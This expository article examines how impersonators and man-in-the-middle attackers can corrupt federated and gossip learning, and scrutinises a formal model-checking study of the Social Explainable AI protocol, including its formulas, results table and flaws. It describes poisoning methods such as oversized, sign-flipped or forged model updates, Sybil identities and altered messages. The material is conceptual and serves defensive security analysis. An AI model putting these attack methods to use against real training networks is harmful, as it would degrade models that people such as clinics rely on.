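# Impersonation and Man-in-the-Middle Attacks on Collaborative Learning: What a Protocol Can Guarantee

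## What is a collaborative learning protocol, and what can an impersonator or a man in the middle do to it?

Collaborative learning is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on data that several owners keep to themselves. Each owner trains on its own machine and shares only the result, usually the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or the changes to them. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) lists among the typical users phones, vehicles and sensors, which each have too little data to train an accurate model alone, and hospitals and banks, which hold large datasets but cannot share them. A collaborative learning protocol is the set of rules for when these machines train, where they send models, and what they do with the models they receive. Each machine is called a participant, and a participant is honest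 if it follows the rules.

In collaborative learning, a participant learns from models it receives over a network. An impersonator may have sent a model, or a man in the middle may have altered it on the way. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, formally checked one protocol against both attacks and concluded that at least one participant still ends with a good model. How much this guarantee helps the other participants depends on how models are passed between them, what the attacker can do, and what exactly the guarantee covers.

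### One round, with a server and without

Suppose five clinics, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dale and Elm, want a model that spots fractures in X-rays. Ash and Birch hold 1,000 labelled X-rays each, Cedar 500, Dale 300 and Elm 200, and no X-ray may leave its clinic. A real model has millions of parameters, but following one is enough here. It starts at 0.50 in every clinic's copy.

If the clinics use a central server, the method is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The server sends the current model to the clinics (in large systems, only to a random fraction of the participants). Each clinic trains it on its own X-rays, and the parameter changes to 0.56 at Ash, 0.62 at Cedar, 0.40 at Dale and 0.80 at Elm, while Birch's stays at 0.50. The clinics send their versions back,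 and the server averages them, weighting each clinic by its share of the data. The new parameter is w = Σ (nᵢ/n)·wᵢ, where wᵢ is the parameter from clinic i, nᵢ is the number of X-rays there and n is the total of 3,000. Ash and Birch count for a third each and Elm for a fifteenth, and the average is 0.55. The server sends this value to all five clinics, and the next round begins.

One reason for every clinic to start from the same copy of the model is that averaging parameters can otherwise produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points. When both models started from the same point, the average performed better than either model alone.

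Gossip learning has no server. Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011), in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, designed it for peer-to-peer networks, where messages arrive late or not at all and machines join and leave. Each participant repeatedly waits a while, then sends its latest model to another participant chosen at random. In the version described in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), the receiver averages the incoming model with its own and then trains the result on its own data.

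Suppose the clinics have trained as before and Ash wakes first. It picks Cedar and sends 0.56. Cedar averages this with its own 0.62 to get 0.59, then trains on its X-rays and ends at, say, 0.61. Birch, Dale and Elm haven't changed, so the five clinics now hold 0.56, 0.50, 0.61, 0.40 and 0.80. Many more exchanges will tend to bring these values closer together, but no step makes them equal, and each clinic reads X-rays with whatever model it has at the time. The rule a participant uses to combine a received model with its own, called the merging rule, doesn't have to be an average. A participant could instead keep whichever of the two models scores better.

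The two designs also spread damage differently. Suppose Elm sends 9.80 instead of 0.80. The server's average rises from 0.55 to 1.15, and every clinic receives it at once. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, note that under plain averaging a single malicious participant can destroy the common model by sending a very large update. In gossip learning, Elm's 9.80 goes to one clinic, perhaps Dale, which merges it with 0.40 and gets 5.10. Ash, Birch and Cedar are unaffected until Dale or Elm sends a value to one of them.

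### Attackers on the link

The entry *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes an attacker "positioned between two communicating parties in order to intercept and/or alter data". The "and/or" matters because it includes attackers who only read the data as well as those who change it.

The weak form of man in the middle can only intercept and redirect models. When Ash sends its model to Cedar, the attacker delivers it to Dale instead and gives Cedar Dale's model. Every model still comes from an honest clinic, so the attacker cannot introduce a 9.80. But it does control who learns from whom, and it could send Elm only the worst models in the network.

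The strong form can also alter, forge or drop messages. *Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026), which studies the training of language models on small devices, models alteration as addition. An honest participant sends an update Δ, and the server receives Δ + z, where the attacker has chosen z. To forge a message, the attacker creates a model from scratch and puts Ash's name on it. Dropping messages requires no knowledge of machine learning. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) cites an attack that significantly degraded the model just by restricting bandwidth and delaying replies.

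Cryptographers have worked with the strong form for decades. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) contrasts a passive eavesdropper, who only taps the line, with an active saboteur, who can obtain any message on the network, change it, replay it, and start conversations as a legitimate user. In one of the paper's examples, the saboteur learns a secret without breaking the encryption, by changing only the sender's name on a message. Ash sends Birch a secret in a form only Birch can decrypt, and Birch's reply returns the secret, encrypted for whoever the message names as its sender. The saboteur intercepts Ash's message, replaces Ash's name with its own, and sends it on. Birch then encrypts the reply for the saboteur, who can read the secret.

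Authors disagree about which form of attack "man in the middle" refers to. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) repeats a classification in which a man in the middle intercepts and relays messages, while changing their content counts as "active eavesdropping". The attacker in the 2023 formal study likewise only intercepts models and passes them on. A protocol that withstands "man-in-the-middle attacks" in this sense may have no defence against an attacker who changes Δ to Δ + z.

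### Attackers in a participant's place

An impersonator acts as if it were one of the participants. An outsider may forge Ash's identity, persuading Cedar that its messages come from Ash, or malicious software may take over Ash's machine. A digital signature (a mark that only Ash's secret key can produce) would expose the forgery but not the takeover, because after a takeover the attacker has the key. Wang, Pal and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Collaborative Machine Learning*, where they say that standard encryption and authentication can deal with weaknesses in communication, but that attacks by malicious or compromised insiders are much harder to handle.

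The two routes also leave different victims. When an outsider uses Ash's name, the real Ash is still an honest participant with a model that the attack could harm. If the attacker instead controls Ash's machine, there is one fewer honest participant, and guarantees made to honest participants no longer cover Ash.

A participant that may behave in any way at all is called Byzantine. The term comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A traitor can send different values to different generals, which is worse than telling them all the same lie. A Byzantine Elm could do the same in gossip learning by sending 9.80 to Dale and a plausible 0.80 to Ash. Cruder attacks are also Byzantine, such as the sign-flip attack that Shrestha and colleagues test. The attacker reverses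 its update and enlarges it, so Elm's honest change of +0.30 might go out as −0.90.

Lamport and colleagues' basic model of Byzantine participants excludes a man in the middle. It assumes that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. A traitorous general can therefore send any message he likes, but he cannot interfere with messages between two loyal generals. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* calls the Dolev–Yao attacker much stronger than the one that work on Byzantine agreement typically assumes, because every message between honest parties passes through it. This attacker still cannot decrypt a message without the right key. A theorem about Byzantine participants therefore protects against attacks on the links only if something else secures them.

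Counting traitors also assumes that each name belongs to a different machine. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave that name to the forging of multiple identities by a single attacker. It showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions that no large network meets. If newcomers must all solve a computational puzzle at the same time, an attacker with twenty times the computing power of the weakest acceptable machine can still pass as twenty participants. If they solve the puzzles at different times, the attacker can pass as any number by reusing the same machine. When twenty invented clinics join the five real ones and all send models equally often, five out of every six models that reach Ash come from the attacker. Signatures don't prevent this, because they can prove which clinic sent a model but not that the clinic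 is real.

How many hostile participants to expect depends heavily on which of these attacks is used. Mozaffari and colleagues found that research on federated learning tends to make one of two assumptions. Studies of taken-over devices assume that the attacker controls under 1% of participants, because breaking into real phones is expensive. Studies of fake participants assume more than 10%, because free emulator software can run many pretend phones on one computer. But fake participants have no real data, which limits the harm they do, and large services such as Google's Gboard keyboard have protections against them. Mozaffari and colleagues add a mixed attacker that breaks into a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake participants more convincing.

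### "At least one" and "every"

Suppose the clinics call a model good if it classifies more than 80% of a common set of test X-rays correctly. The 80% is the quality threshold, k. All five clinics are honest, but an attacker has attacked the links between them. The table shows three possible outcomes, with made-up accuracies in per cent.

| Ending | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dale | Elm | Best | Average | Worst |
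|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm ruined | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 54 | 92 | 82 | 54 |
| Only Ash spared | 92 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 52 | 92 | 61 | 52 |
| All mediocre | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 81 |

An existential guarantee means that at least one honest participant ends with a good model, so it depends only on the best honest score. For methods that return a list of models, it means that at least one model on the list is good. A universal guarantee means that every honest participant ends with a good model, so it depends on the worst honest score. All three endings satisfy the existential guarantee. Only "All mediocre" satisfies the universal one, even though its best model is weaker than the best model in either of the other endings.

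The best score is 92 whether one clinic is ruined or four. The average differs between those two cases, but it is 82 both when Elm is ruined and when every clinic is mediocre, even though Elm's patients get a reading little better than a coin toss in the first case. An average above the threshold proves that at least one model is good, since the scores cannot all lie below their mean, but it proves nothing about the worst-off clinic. An attacker must spoil all five models to break the existential guarantee, but only Elm's to break the universal one.

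Each row of the table is a single ending, but a guarantee also has to cover endings that nobody has observed. It therefore has to hold across the attacker's possible strategies. A strategy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it can observe, such as "whenever a model is on its way to Elm, deliver Dale's instead". A defence that defeats this strategy may fail against another. Shrestha and colleagues let their attackers draw on a mixture of sign flips, noise, scaling and wholesale replacement of the model, which is a better test than one fixed attack but still covers only a sample of the possible strategies.

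A run is one complete sequence of events that the protocol permits. Even one fixed strategy allows many runs, because gossip participants pick their partners at random and messages can get lost. Elm may hear from Ash early in one run and never in another. The claim that some run ends well is therefore much weaker than the claim that every run does.

A promise should also specify whether the model is good at some moment, at a fixed end, or from some moment onwards. The loop that Ormándi and colleagues describe has no stopping point, and a clinic with a 92% model tonight may merge it with a bad one tomorrow. The existential guarantee is also ambiguous about time. "At every moment, some clinic has a good model" is true if Ash has one on Monday and only Birch has one on Tuesday, so no clinic can rely on its own model for two days running.

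When all participants use one shared model, as in plain federated learning, they all get the same score on the common test set, so the existential and universal guarantees coincide. (The scores could differ if each clinic tested the model on its own patients instead.) On the common test set, the two guarantees can differ only if participants have different models. Gossip learning produces different models from the first exchange. An attacker can also produce them in a federated system by altering the model sent from the server to Elm and leaving the other four copies unchanged.

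## What did the formal check of the Social Explainable AI protocol test and find?

The protocol that Kurpiewski and colleagues checked has no server, so the existential and universal guarantees can differ. It comes from Social Explainable AI, a European research project led by Italy's National Research Council from March 2021 to October 2024. According to the Central European University (CEU), which took part, the project aimed to give every person a "Personal AI Valet", a platform that stores the person's data, trains models on it and deals with other people's valets on the person's behalf. The valets would build shared models from their local ones. UKRI's *SAI*, the British research funder's page on the project, lists traffic management, fake-news detection and pandemic tracking among the planned uses.

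Early attempts to build such a network used gossip learning. Kurpiewski and colleagues at the Polish Academy of Sciences, one of the project's partners, objected that research had looked only at whether the valets would do their job, and not at what a malicious participant could do to them. They wrote a formal description of the protocol, added an attacker, and used a program to work out which outcomes the attacker could force.

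Kurpiewski and colleagues left nearly all of the machine learning out of their description because they wanted to study how participants interact, not to verify one particular learning algorithm. The description contains no X-rays, parameters or test set, and it reduces a participant's model to a quality score of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is best.

### Gathering, learning and sharing

An honest participant first gathers up to two units of data, and the amount determines whether its data count as incomplete, complete or excessive. It then trains its model, and each training step adds to a counter. If the counter is too low when training stops, the model is undertrained. If it is too high, the model is overtrained, meaning it fits its own data so closely that it does badly on new cases. The model loses a point in either case and gains one if it is properly trained. Scores stay between 0 and 2.

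The numbers in the printed code don't quite fit this description. A training step adds 1 to the counter if the data are incomplete, 2 if they are complete and 3 if they are excessive, but a model counts as properly trained only when the counter is exactly 1. A participant with complete data therefore goes straight from undertrained to overtrained. A participant can gain a point by training only if it stops gathering before it collects any data and then trains for one step. It can still score 2, because it can return to training after sharing its model and gain a second point.

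In the sharing phase, the participants form a ring. If the five clinics used this protocol, Ash would send its model to Birch, Birch to Cedar, Cedar to Dale, Dale to Elm, and Elm back to Ash. Odd-numbered participants (Ash, Cedar and Elm) receive before they send, and even-numbered ones send first, because if all five waited to receive, nobody would ever send. A receiver can accept or reject a model depending on the model's quality. If it accepts, its new score is the higher of its own score and the sender's.

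Suppose Birch has a score of 2 and the others have 0. Birch sends its model first, which raises Cedar to 2, and Cedar then raises Dale to 2. But Dale had already sent its old model to Elm, so Elm and Ash still have 0 at the end of the round. In the second round, Dale raises Elm to 2, and Elm raises Ash. All five clinics now have a score of 2, unless one has spoiled its model by training badly in between.

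The code that Kurpiewski and colleagues printed with the study is less clear about the merging rule. A comment describes the merged score as an average, but the instruction below it sets the receiver's score from the sender's alone and doesn't test whether to accept the model. A bad model can hurt a participant that averages the two scores or copies the sender's, but not one that keeps the better score. Follow-up models from 2023 and 2024 vary the merging rule.

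### The intruder

Kurpiewski and colleagues call the attacker the intruder and give it two forms. The weak form is a man in the middle, which has no data and no place in the ring. In the code, it holds only the last score it intercepted and cannot change that score before passing it on.

In the impersonator attack, malicious software takes over a participant's machine. The impersonator doesn't gather data or train, and it chooses a score of 0, 1 or 2 before sending a model to the next participant. Kurpiewski and colleagues describe this as faking the model's quality to trick the next participant into accepting it. But the code uses a single variable for both the claimed and the real quality, so if the impersonator chooses 2, the next participant ends up with a 2. The formal model therefore cannot represent a worthless model falsely labeled 2.

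### Checking every run

Model checking covers every run that a description of the system allows, whereas simulating this protocol a thousand times would cover only a thousand runs. The "model" is that description, not a machine-learning model. Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, proposed the method in the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) explain in *Model Checking* that an engineer describes a system as a graph of states and the possible steps between them, and writes the required property in temporal logic, a logic for statements about change over time. A program then searches the graph to determine whether the property holds. If it doesn't, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run that shows the failure.

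Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p is true now and at every later moment, as in "Elm always has a good model from now on." F p means that p is true now or at some later moment, as in "Elm has a good model at some point."

The graph for the valets comes from an asynchronous multi-agent system, in which each agent (here a participant or the intruder) has its own small set of states and its own events. A private event, such as a training step at Ash, changes only Ash's state, and private events at different agents can happen in any order. A shared event, such as Ash sending its model to Birch, can happen only when both agents are ready, and it can change both their states. The state of the whole system combines the states of all the agents, so n agents with m states each can have up to mⁿ combinations. Five agents with 40 states each can have more than 100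 million. Clarke and colleagues call this state explosion and consider it the major problem in model checking.

### What an agent can force

Older temporal logics can express that a property holds on every run or on some run. Neither is quite right for describing an attack, because "every run" includes runs where the intruder acts foolishly, and "some run" includes runs where the honest participants happen to ruin their own models. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) added a way to express what particular agents can force.

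The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes ψ true whatever all the other agents do. Alur and colleagues explain it as a game between two players. The protagonist makes every choice that belongs to the agents in A, and the antagonist makes all the others. The formula is true if the protagonist has a winning strategy. If A contains every agent, the antagonist has no choices to make, so the formula means that ψ holds on some run. If A is empty, the antagonist makes every choice, so the formula means that ψ holds on every run.

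In *STV+Reductions*, Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues (2021) use a self-driving taxi as an example. The formula ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G¬fatality means that the taxi can drive so that nobody is ever killed, whatever other road users do. The formula ⟨⟨taxi, passenger⟩⟩F destination means that the taxi and the passenger can together make sure of arriving, which is a weaker claim than saying the taxi can do so alone.

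In the check of the valets, A contains only the intruder, so the antagonist makes all the honest participants' choices, including how much data each one gathers and when it stops training. The formula is true only if the intruder's strategy succeeds against every combination of these choices, including the best possible defence.

The intruder's strategy must also be one it could carry out. The intruder has imperfect information, so it must act the same way in any two situations that look the same to it. It is also memoryless, so its choice depends only on its own current state and not on how it got there.

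### Why an exact answer is out of reach

If the intruder could see the whole system, the program could use elimination to find what the intruder can force. To check a G property, the program starts with every state in which the property holds. It removes each state from which the intruder cannot keep the next state in the set, and repeats this until a pass removes nothing. From any remaining state, the intruder can keep the property true forever. The remaining set is called a fixpoint because another pass would not change it, and finding it takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

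This method fails when the intruder cannot see everything. Suppose the intruder has intercepted a model and must send it to Dale if Elm is still training, but to Elm if Elm has finished. If the intruder cannot tell whether Elm has finished, no single action works in both cases. Elimination checks the two states separately, finds a good action for each, and wrongly keeps both states. An exact program has to consider whole strategies. With three choices in each of 20 situations that the intruder can tell apart, there are 3²⁰ strategies, or about 3.5 billion. Better searches don't have to try each one, but the problem is still NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Kurpiewski and colleagues considered an exact check infeasible.

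Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, replaced the exact question with two easier ones. For the upper bound, they check whether the agent could succeed if it saw everything. If it fails even then, the real agent must fail too. For the lower bound, they change the elimination so that one plan must work from all the states the agent cannot tell apart. Any strategy found in this way is one the real agent can carry out, but the search may miss others. Writing φ for the original formula, the relation is:

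lower bound true ⇒ φ true ⇒ upper bound true

φ is true if the lower bound is true, and false if the upper bound is false. Otherwise, the method gives no answer. When φ is about what a single agent can force, as it is with the intruder, computing both bounds takes time proportional to the size of the graph times the length of φ.

How often the bounds agree depends on the system. Jamroga and colleagues tried them on a small election in which someone coerces voters into backing a candidate. With three voters, the graph had 3,375 states. The two bounds agreed after less than a fifth of a second of checking, while an exact model checker had not finished after 48 hours. The bounds also agreed on every small bridge endgame tested, but in a version where the player could not see the cards on the table until the end of each trick, they agreed on only 80% of hands with three cards each. Jamroga and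 colleagues concluded that the method was no use for two standard test problems, in which players forget their own earlier moves.

Kurpiewski and colleagues used a 2019 version of the method, which is built into their model checker, STV (short for Strategic Verifier).

### Two formulas about the intruder

They checked two formulas for each attack. Here I is the intruder, q₁ to qₙ are the participants' scores, "shared" is true once the models have been shared, and k is the quality threshold:

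φ1 = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → (q₁ ≤ k ∧ … ∧ qₙ ≤ k))

φ2 = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → (q₁ ≤ k ∨ … ∨ qₙ ≤ k))

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula φ1 means that the intruder has a strategy to ensure that, whenever the models have been shared, every honest participant's score is at most k, so none of them has a good model. The formula φ2 means that the intruder can ensure that at least one honest participant's score is at most k. That participant can change between rounds, so Elm could be the victim after one round and Cedar after the next.

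If φ1 is true, φ2 must be too, since an intruder that can deny every participant a good model can deny one to a single participant. That leaves three possible results. If both formulas are true, the intruder can deny everyone a good model, so neither an existential nor a universal guarantee is possible. If only φ2 is true, the intruder can always deny someone a good model, so a universal guarantee is impossible, but the intruder cannot be sure of denying everyone. If both are false, the intruder cannot be sure of denying even one participant a good model.

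Kurpiewski and colleagues don't state the value of k, but their results imply that it is 0 or 1. No score exceeds 2, so with k = 2 both formulas would be true whatever anyone did, and φ1 was false. Scores of 1 and 2 both count as good if k = 0, but only a score of 2 does if k = 1.

### The results

STV found φ1 false and φ2 true in all seven systems it managed to check. The bounds were conclusive in every case. The table gives the size of each system and the times in seconds.

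| Attacker | Agents | States | Transitions | Time to build graph | Time for φ1 (false) | Time for φ2 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Impersonator | 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 28 | 151 | 202 |
| Impersonator | 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 1,284 | 5,061 | 5,102 |
| Impersonator | 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 7,845 | 25,828 | 25,916 |
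| Impersonator | 6 | timeout | | | | |
| Man in the middle | 3 | 23,966 | 67,666 | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| Man in the middle | 4 | 4,798,302 | 20,257,664 | 875 | 3,810 | 3,882 |
| Man in the middle | 5 | 71,529,973 | 503,249,452 | 5,688 | 19,074 | 20,103 |
| Man in the middle | 6 | timeout | | | | |

STV can return "false" only when the upper bound is false, and the upper bound assumes an intruder that sees everything. The "false" result for φ1 therefore means that even an intruder that knew every participant's state at every moment would have no strategy that was sure to keep all the scores at or below k.

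The φ2 result for the impersonator is harder to interpret. If one of the two agents in the smallest system is the impersonator, there is only one honest participant. "Every honest score" and "at least one honest score" then mean the same thing, so φ1 and φ2 should have the same answer, but STV found φ1 false and φ2 true. The count of two might leave out the impersonator, but then 886 states would be too few, because two honest participants following the printed code can be in more than 1,200 joint states before they share anything. A more likely explanation is that the formulas include the impersonator's own score. The impersonator can set that score to 0 at any time, which would make φ2 true without harming anyone. The man in the middle isn't a member of the ring, so the results for that attack don't raise the same doubt.

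If the number of agents includes the attacker, the largest systems had four honest participants. Checking either formula for the five-agent impersonator system took about seven of the eight hours allowed, on a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory. STV keeps every state and transition in memory, as Kurpiewski and colleagues explained in 2021, so state explosion affects it directly. The growth in the table is uneven. Adding a fourth agent to the impersonator system multiplied the number of states by 82, but adding a fifth multiplied it by only 14. The two factors should be closer if each new participant were a copy of the others, and Kurpiewski and colleagues don't explain the difference.

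They still see the size of these systems as a considerable achievement for such a hard problem. Larger networks would need a different technique. One candidate is assume-guarantee verification, used in a version of the tool that *STV+AGR* (2022) describes. It checks the parts of a system separately, using assumptions about how the rest behaves, so the program doesn't have to build the whole graph at once.

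In the preprint of their study, Kurpiewski and colleagues concluded from the falsity of φ1 that the attacks can deny some participants a good model, and from the truth of φ2 that the design "guarantees that at least one good quality PAIV will be achieved" (PAIV stands for Personal AI Valet). These inferences are the wrong way round, because φ2 is about the intruder's power to keep a participant from getting a good model. In the published version, they swapped the two inferences, concluding from φ2 that both attacks can prevent some participants from getting a good model, and from φ1 that the intruder "cannot disrupt all PAIVs, even with its best attack".

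They describe the work as in progress and the results as preliminary. The published wording is also more careful than the preprint's, because φ1 being false shows only that the intruder has no strategy that succeeds on every run. Some runs could still leave no one with a good model.

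## Does that check prove that one good model is always reached?

No, because the printed protocol allows runs in which nobody ever gets a good model, even without an intruder. An honest participant may skip gathering data, skip training, share whatever model it has, and then wait forever. If all five clinics do this and their scores start at 0, the scores stay at 0.

The study's preprint based its guarantee on the wrong formula. The published version relies on φ1 instead, as does Kurpiewski's doctoral thesis, *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (2025), which says it is clear "that an intruder cannot compromise all PAIVs". Whether that follows depends on what it means for φ1 to be false.

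### Negating φ1

Let σ be a strategy of the intruder, π a run that can occur when the intruder follows σ, and t a moment in that run. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", φ1 becomes:

φ1: ∃σ ∀π ∀t (shared → (q₁ ≤ k ∧ … ∧ qₙ ≤ k))

To negate it, swap each ∃ with ∀ and negate the part in brackets. "If the participants have shared, every score is at most k" fails only when they have shared and some score is above k. The result is:

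not φ1: ∀σ ∃π ∃t (shared ∧ (q₁ > k ∨ … ∨ qₙ > k))

The check shows that, whatever the intruder's strategy, at least one run has a moment after sharing when some participant has a good model. That run may require every clinic to train perfectly and every message to arrive in a convenient order, and the good model may be gone by the next round. φ1 would still be false if the intruder ruined every model on all runs but one.

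Since φ1 is false, the intruder has no sure way to stop the participants from ever sharing. If it had one, "shared → …" would be true at every moment, which would make φ1 true.

φ2 has the same opening quantifiers as φ1, but STV found it true. That is a much stronger kind of result, because a single strategy then works on every run and after every exchange, however well the clinics train. Kurpiewski explains this difference in his thesis when he discusses Selene, an electronic voting protocol. If a formula about a coercer's power is false, he writes, "it does not mean that the system is always able to defend itself". He then counted the situations in which the coercer could still succeed. In one system with two voters and three candidates, the coercer had no strategy that was sure to expose a disobedient voter. But in at least 168 of the 378 states that followed the publication of the votes,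 he could do it. The thesis contains no such count for the valets.

### Stronger promises

Let "good" mean that the participants have shared and at least one score is above k. Then φ1 is ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G¬good, where ¬ means "not". Let H be the group of honest participants, and let "learn" mean that every member of H keeps getting its turn, trains properly in every round and completes its exchanges. The table compares the negation of φ1 with three guarantees that a designer might prefer.

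| Promise | Formula | Status in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder cannot be sure of denying everyone a good model | ¬⟨⟨I⟩⟩G¬good | True in all seven systems |
| Every run reaches a good model | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F good | False, because participants may skip training |
| Every run with proper learning reaches a good model | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(learn → F good) | No reported check |
| The honest participants have a joint strategy that reaches a good model | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F good | No reported check |

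All four are about reaching a good model at some point. To guarantee a good model after every exchange, a designer would need G(shared → (q₁ > k ∨ … ∨ qₙ > k)) instead of F good.

The condition that everyone keeps getting a turn matters because an asynchronous system can have runs in which one participant acts forever while the others do nothing. Alur and colleagues add fairness constraints to their game structures to model asynchronous systems. The 2023 definition of a run has no such constraint.

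The third promise is the most natural one, since no protocol can help clinics that refuse to learn. For the impersonator, it can be worked out by hand if receivers keep the higher of the two scores, as the study's text says they do. Proper training raises a clinic's score from 0 to 1 in the first round and to 2 in the second, and no message can lower a score under this rule. The impersonator cannot stall the ring either, because its printed code makes it send and then receive after it has chosen a score. After two rounds, every clinic that trained properly has a score of 2, which is above k whether k is 0 or 1.

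But a clinic that ignored every incoming model would also reach a good model. Under this rule, the good model comes from the clinic's own training, and the protocol only has to avoid spoiling it. The strength of the result also depends on the threshold k, which is unstated. With k = 0, a single properly trained model makes φ1 false, while with k = 1, a clinic needs two successful rounds of training or a model from someone who had them.

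### A game that neither side can be sure of winning

The fourth promise does not always follow from the first. If the attacker has no winning strategy, the defenders must have one in a game like chess but without draws, where players take turns and see everything. When a player cannot see what the other has done, it is possible that neither side has one.

Suppose Ash is the only honest participant, and it needs to download a good model from one of two servers. The intruder first replaces the model on one link with a worthless one. Ash then downloads from one of the links without knowing which the intruder chose.

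| | Ash uses link 1 | Ash uses link 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder corrupts link 1 | Bad model | Good model |
| Intruder corrupts link 2 | Good model | Bad model |

Each row contains a good model, so the intruder has no strategy that is sure to prevent one, and ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G¬good is false. Each column contains a bad model, so Ash has no strategy that is sure to reach a good one, and ⟨⟨Ash⟩⟩F good is also false.

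Letting the intruder see everything would not change this, because it has to act before Ash chooses. The upper bound that STV computes would therefore be false, as it was for φ1. Ash would always win if it could see which link was corrupt. Without that knowledge, it can toss a coin and get a good model half the time, whatever the intruder does. The formulas in the 2023 study don't include probabilities, but Jamroga and Kurpiewski present a newer branch of STV, called PSTV, that handles probabilistic behaviour.

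For the valets, the false upper bound means that a single player could guarantee a good model if it saw everything, controlled every honest participant and the order of events, and could respond to the intruder's latest move. Real participants see only their own state and the messages they receive, and they don't control the order of events.

To find out what they can achieve, someone would have to check ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F good directly. Kurpiewski and colleagues suggest this kind of check in their introduction, to test whether a given number of uncompromised participants is enough to prevent an attack, but report results only for the intruder's strategies.

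Checking a group is also harder than checking a single intruder. For the lower bound, Kurpiewski requires a group's plan to work from every state in its "common knowledge" neighbourhood, which is built by chaining states that some member cannot tell apart. If Ash confuses state 1 with state 2, and Cedar confuses state 2 with state 3, the plan must work from all three. If participants see only their own training, the chain could cover most of the graph. The lower bound might then fail to find a joint strategy even if one exists.

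### Whose scores does φ2 count?

The smallest impersonator system and the argument about proper training both give reason to suspect that φ2 includes the impersonator's own score. If every honest clinic can reach 2 and stay there, the impersonator cannot keep any of them at or below k. φ2 should then be false if it counts only honest participants, but STV found it true in all four impersonator systems. Either the formula includes the impersonator's score, or STV checked a different merging rule from the one in the text.

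The definitions don't make clear whether the formulas cover the impersonator's score. Kurpiewski and colleagues say that the formulas concern honest agents, but the scores in them run from 1 to n, and the study defines n as the number of all agents in a multi-agent system. The printed impersonator is agent 2, so if the range includes it, its own score of 0 is enough to make φ2 true. φ1 doesn't have this problem, because an impersonator that wants every score to be low can keep its own at 0. The strategy then fails only if an honest participant gets a good model.

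It is also unclear whether the man in the middle can keep a participant's score down. If receivers keep the higher score, it could do so only by delaying messages. The printed code for honest participants contains no exchanges with the man in the middle, so it doesn't show whether that is possible.

The other published material doesn't answer these questions. The merging instruction has a percent sign before the sender's score. The sign might stand for a merging operation or might just fetch the value. The man in the middle's instruction for storing a score has no percent sign. The README in the tool's code repository, by Kurpiewski, Pazderski and Kim (2017), lists a command that generates a specification for Social Explainable AI, but it doesn't explain the sign or give k or the range. A complete STV specification can include the formula to be checked, as a train-control example in Kurpiewski's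 thesis does, but the thesis prints the code for the valets without the formula. It also never defines "shared", so a reader can't tell whether "shared" stays true while participants train for the next round.

### A bad model that claims to be good

The printed code uses one variable for both the claimed and the true quality of the impersonator's model, so as soon as someone believes a false claim, the code treats it as true.

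Suppose malicious software controls Birch's machine, and the other four clinics have models that deserve a score of 1. Birch sends Cedar a worthless model labelled 2. Cedar accepts it because of the label and passes it to Dale. In the second round, Dale passes it to Elm, and Elm passes it to Ash. If nobody tests or trains a model along the way, all four honest clinics end up with a worthless model. In the formal model, the same messages give all four a score of 2, which is the best possible outcome.

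A more faithful model would give each participant separate variables for its claimed score, which receivers would use to decide, and its true score, which the formulas would use. φ1 might still be false in that model, because the fake reaches Elm only in the second round, and by then Elm could have trained its own model to a true score of 2 and have no reason to replace it. But the published check doesn't establish this, because it leaves out the false score claims that make an impersonator dangerous.

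### Does the intruder's lack of memory matter?

The restriction to memoryless strategies seems severe. The man in the middle can act only on the last score it intercepted, and delivering a model doesn't change that score. If its rule is to deliver to Birch whenever that score is 0, then after intercepting a 0 it will keep delivering to Birch and never intercept another model. A real attacker could alternate between delivering and intercepting.

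Neither result depends on the intruder being memoryless, however. If a memoryless intruder can make φ2 true, so can one with a memory, because it can follow the same strategy. The φ1 result comes from the upper bound, where the program removes a state only if the other agents can answer any move by the intruder with a step to a state already removed. These answers eventually lead to a state where someone has a good model, and the intruder can't prevent this by remembering earlier moves. Memory could still matter for other formulas, and *NatSTV*, by Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga, extends the tool to strategies with recall.

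The definition of a run may matter more. In the preprint, honest participants can choose any available event, so they might never respond to the intruder. The published version assumes that they respond whenever a matching event is available. Both versions report identical results and running times, so it is unclear which definition STV used. Under the preprint's definition, the run that defeats a man in the middle could be one on which the clinics never respond to the intruder.

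### The case for a simple model

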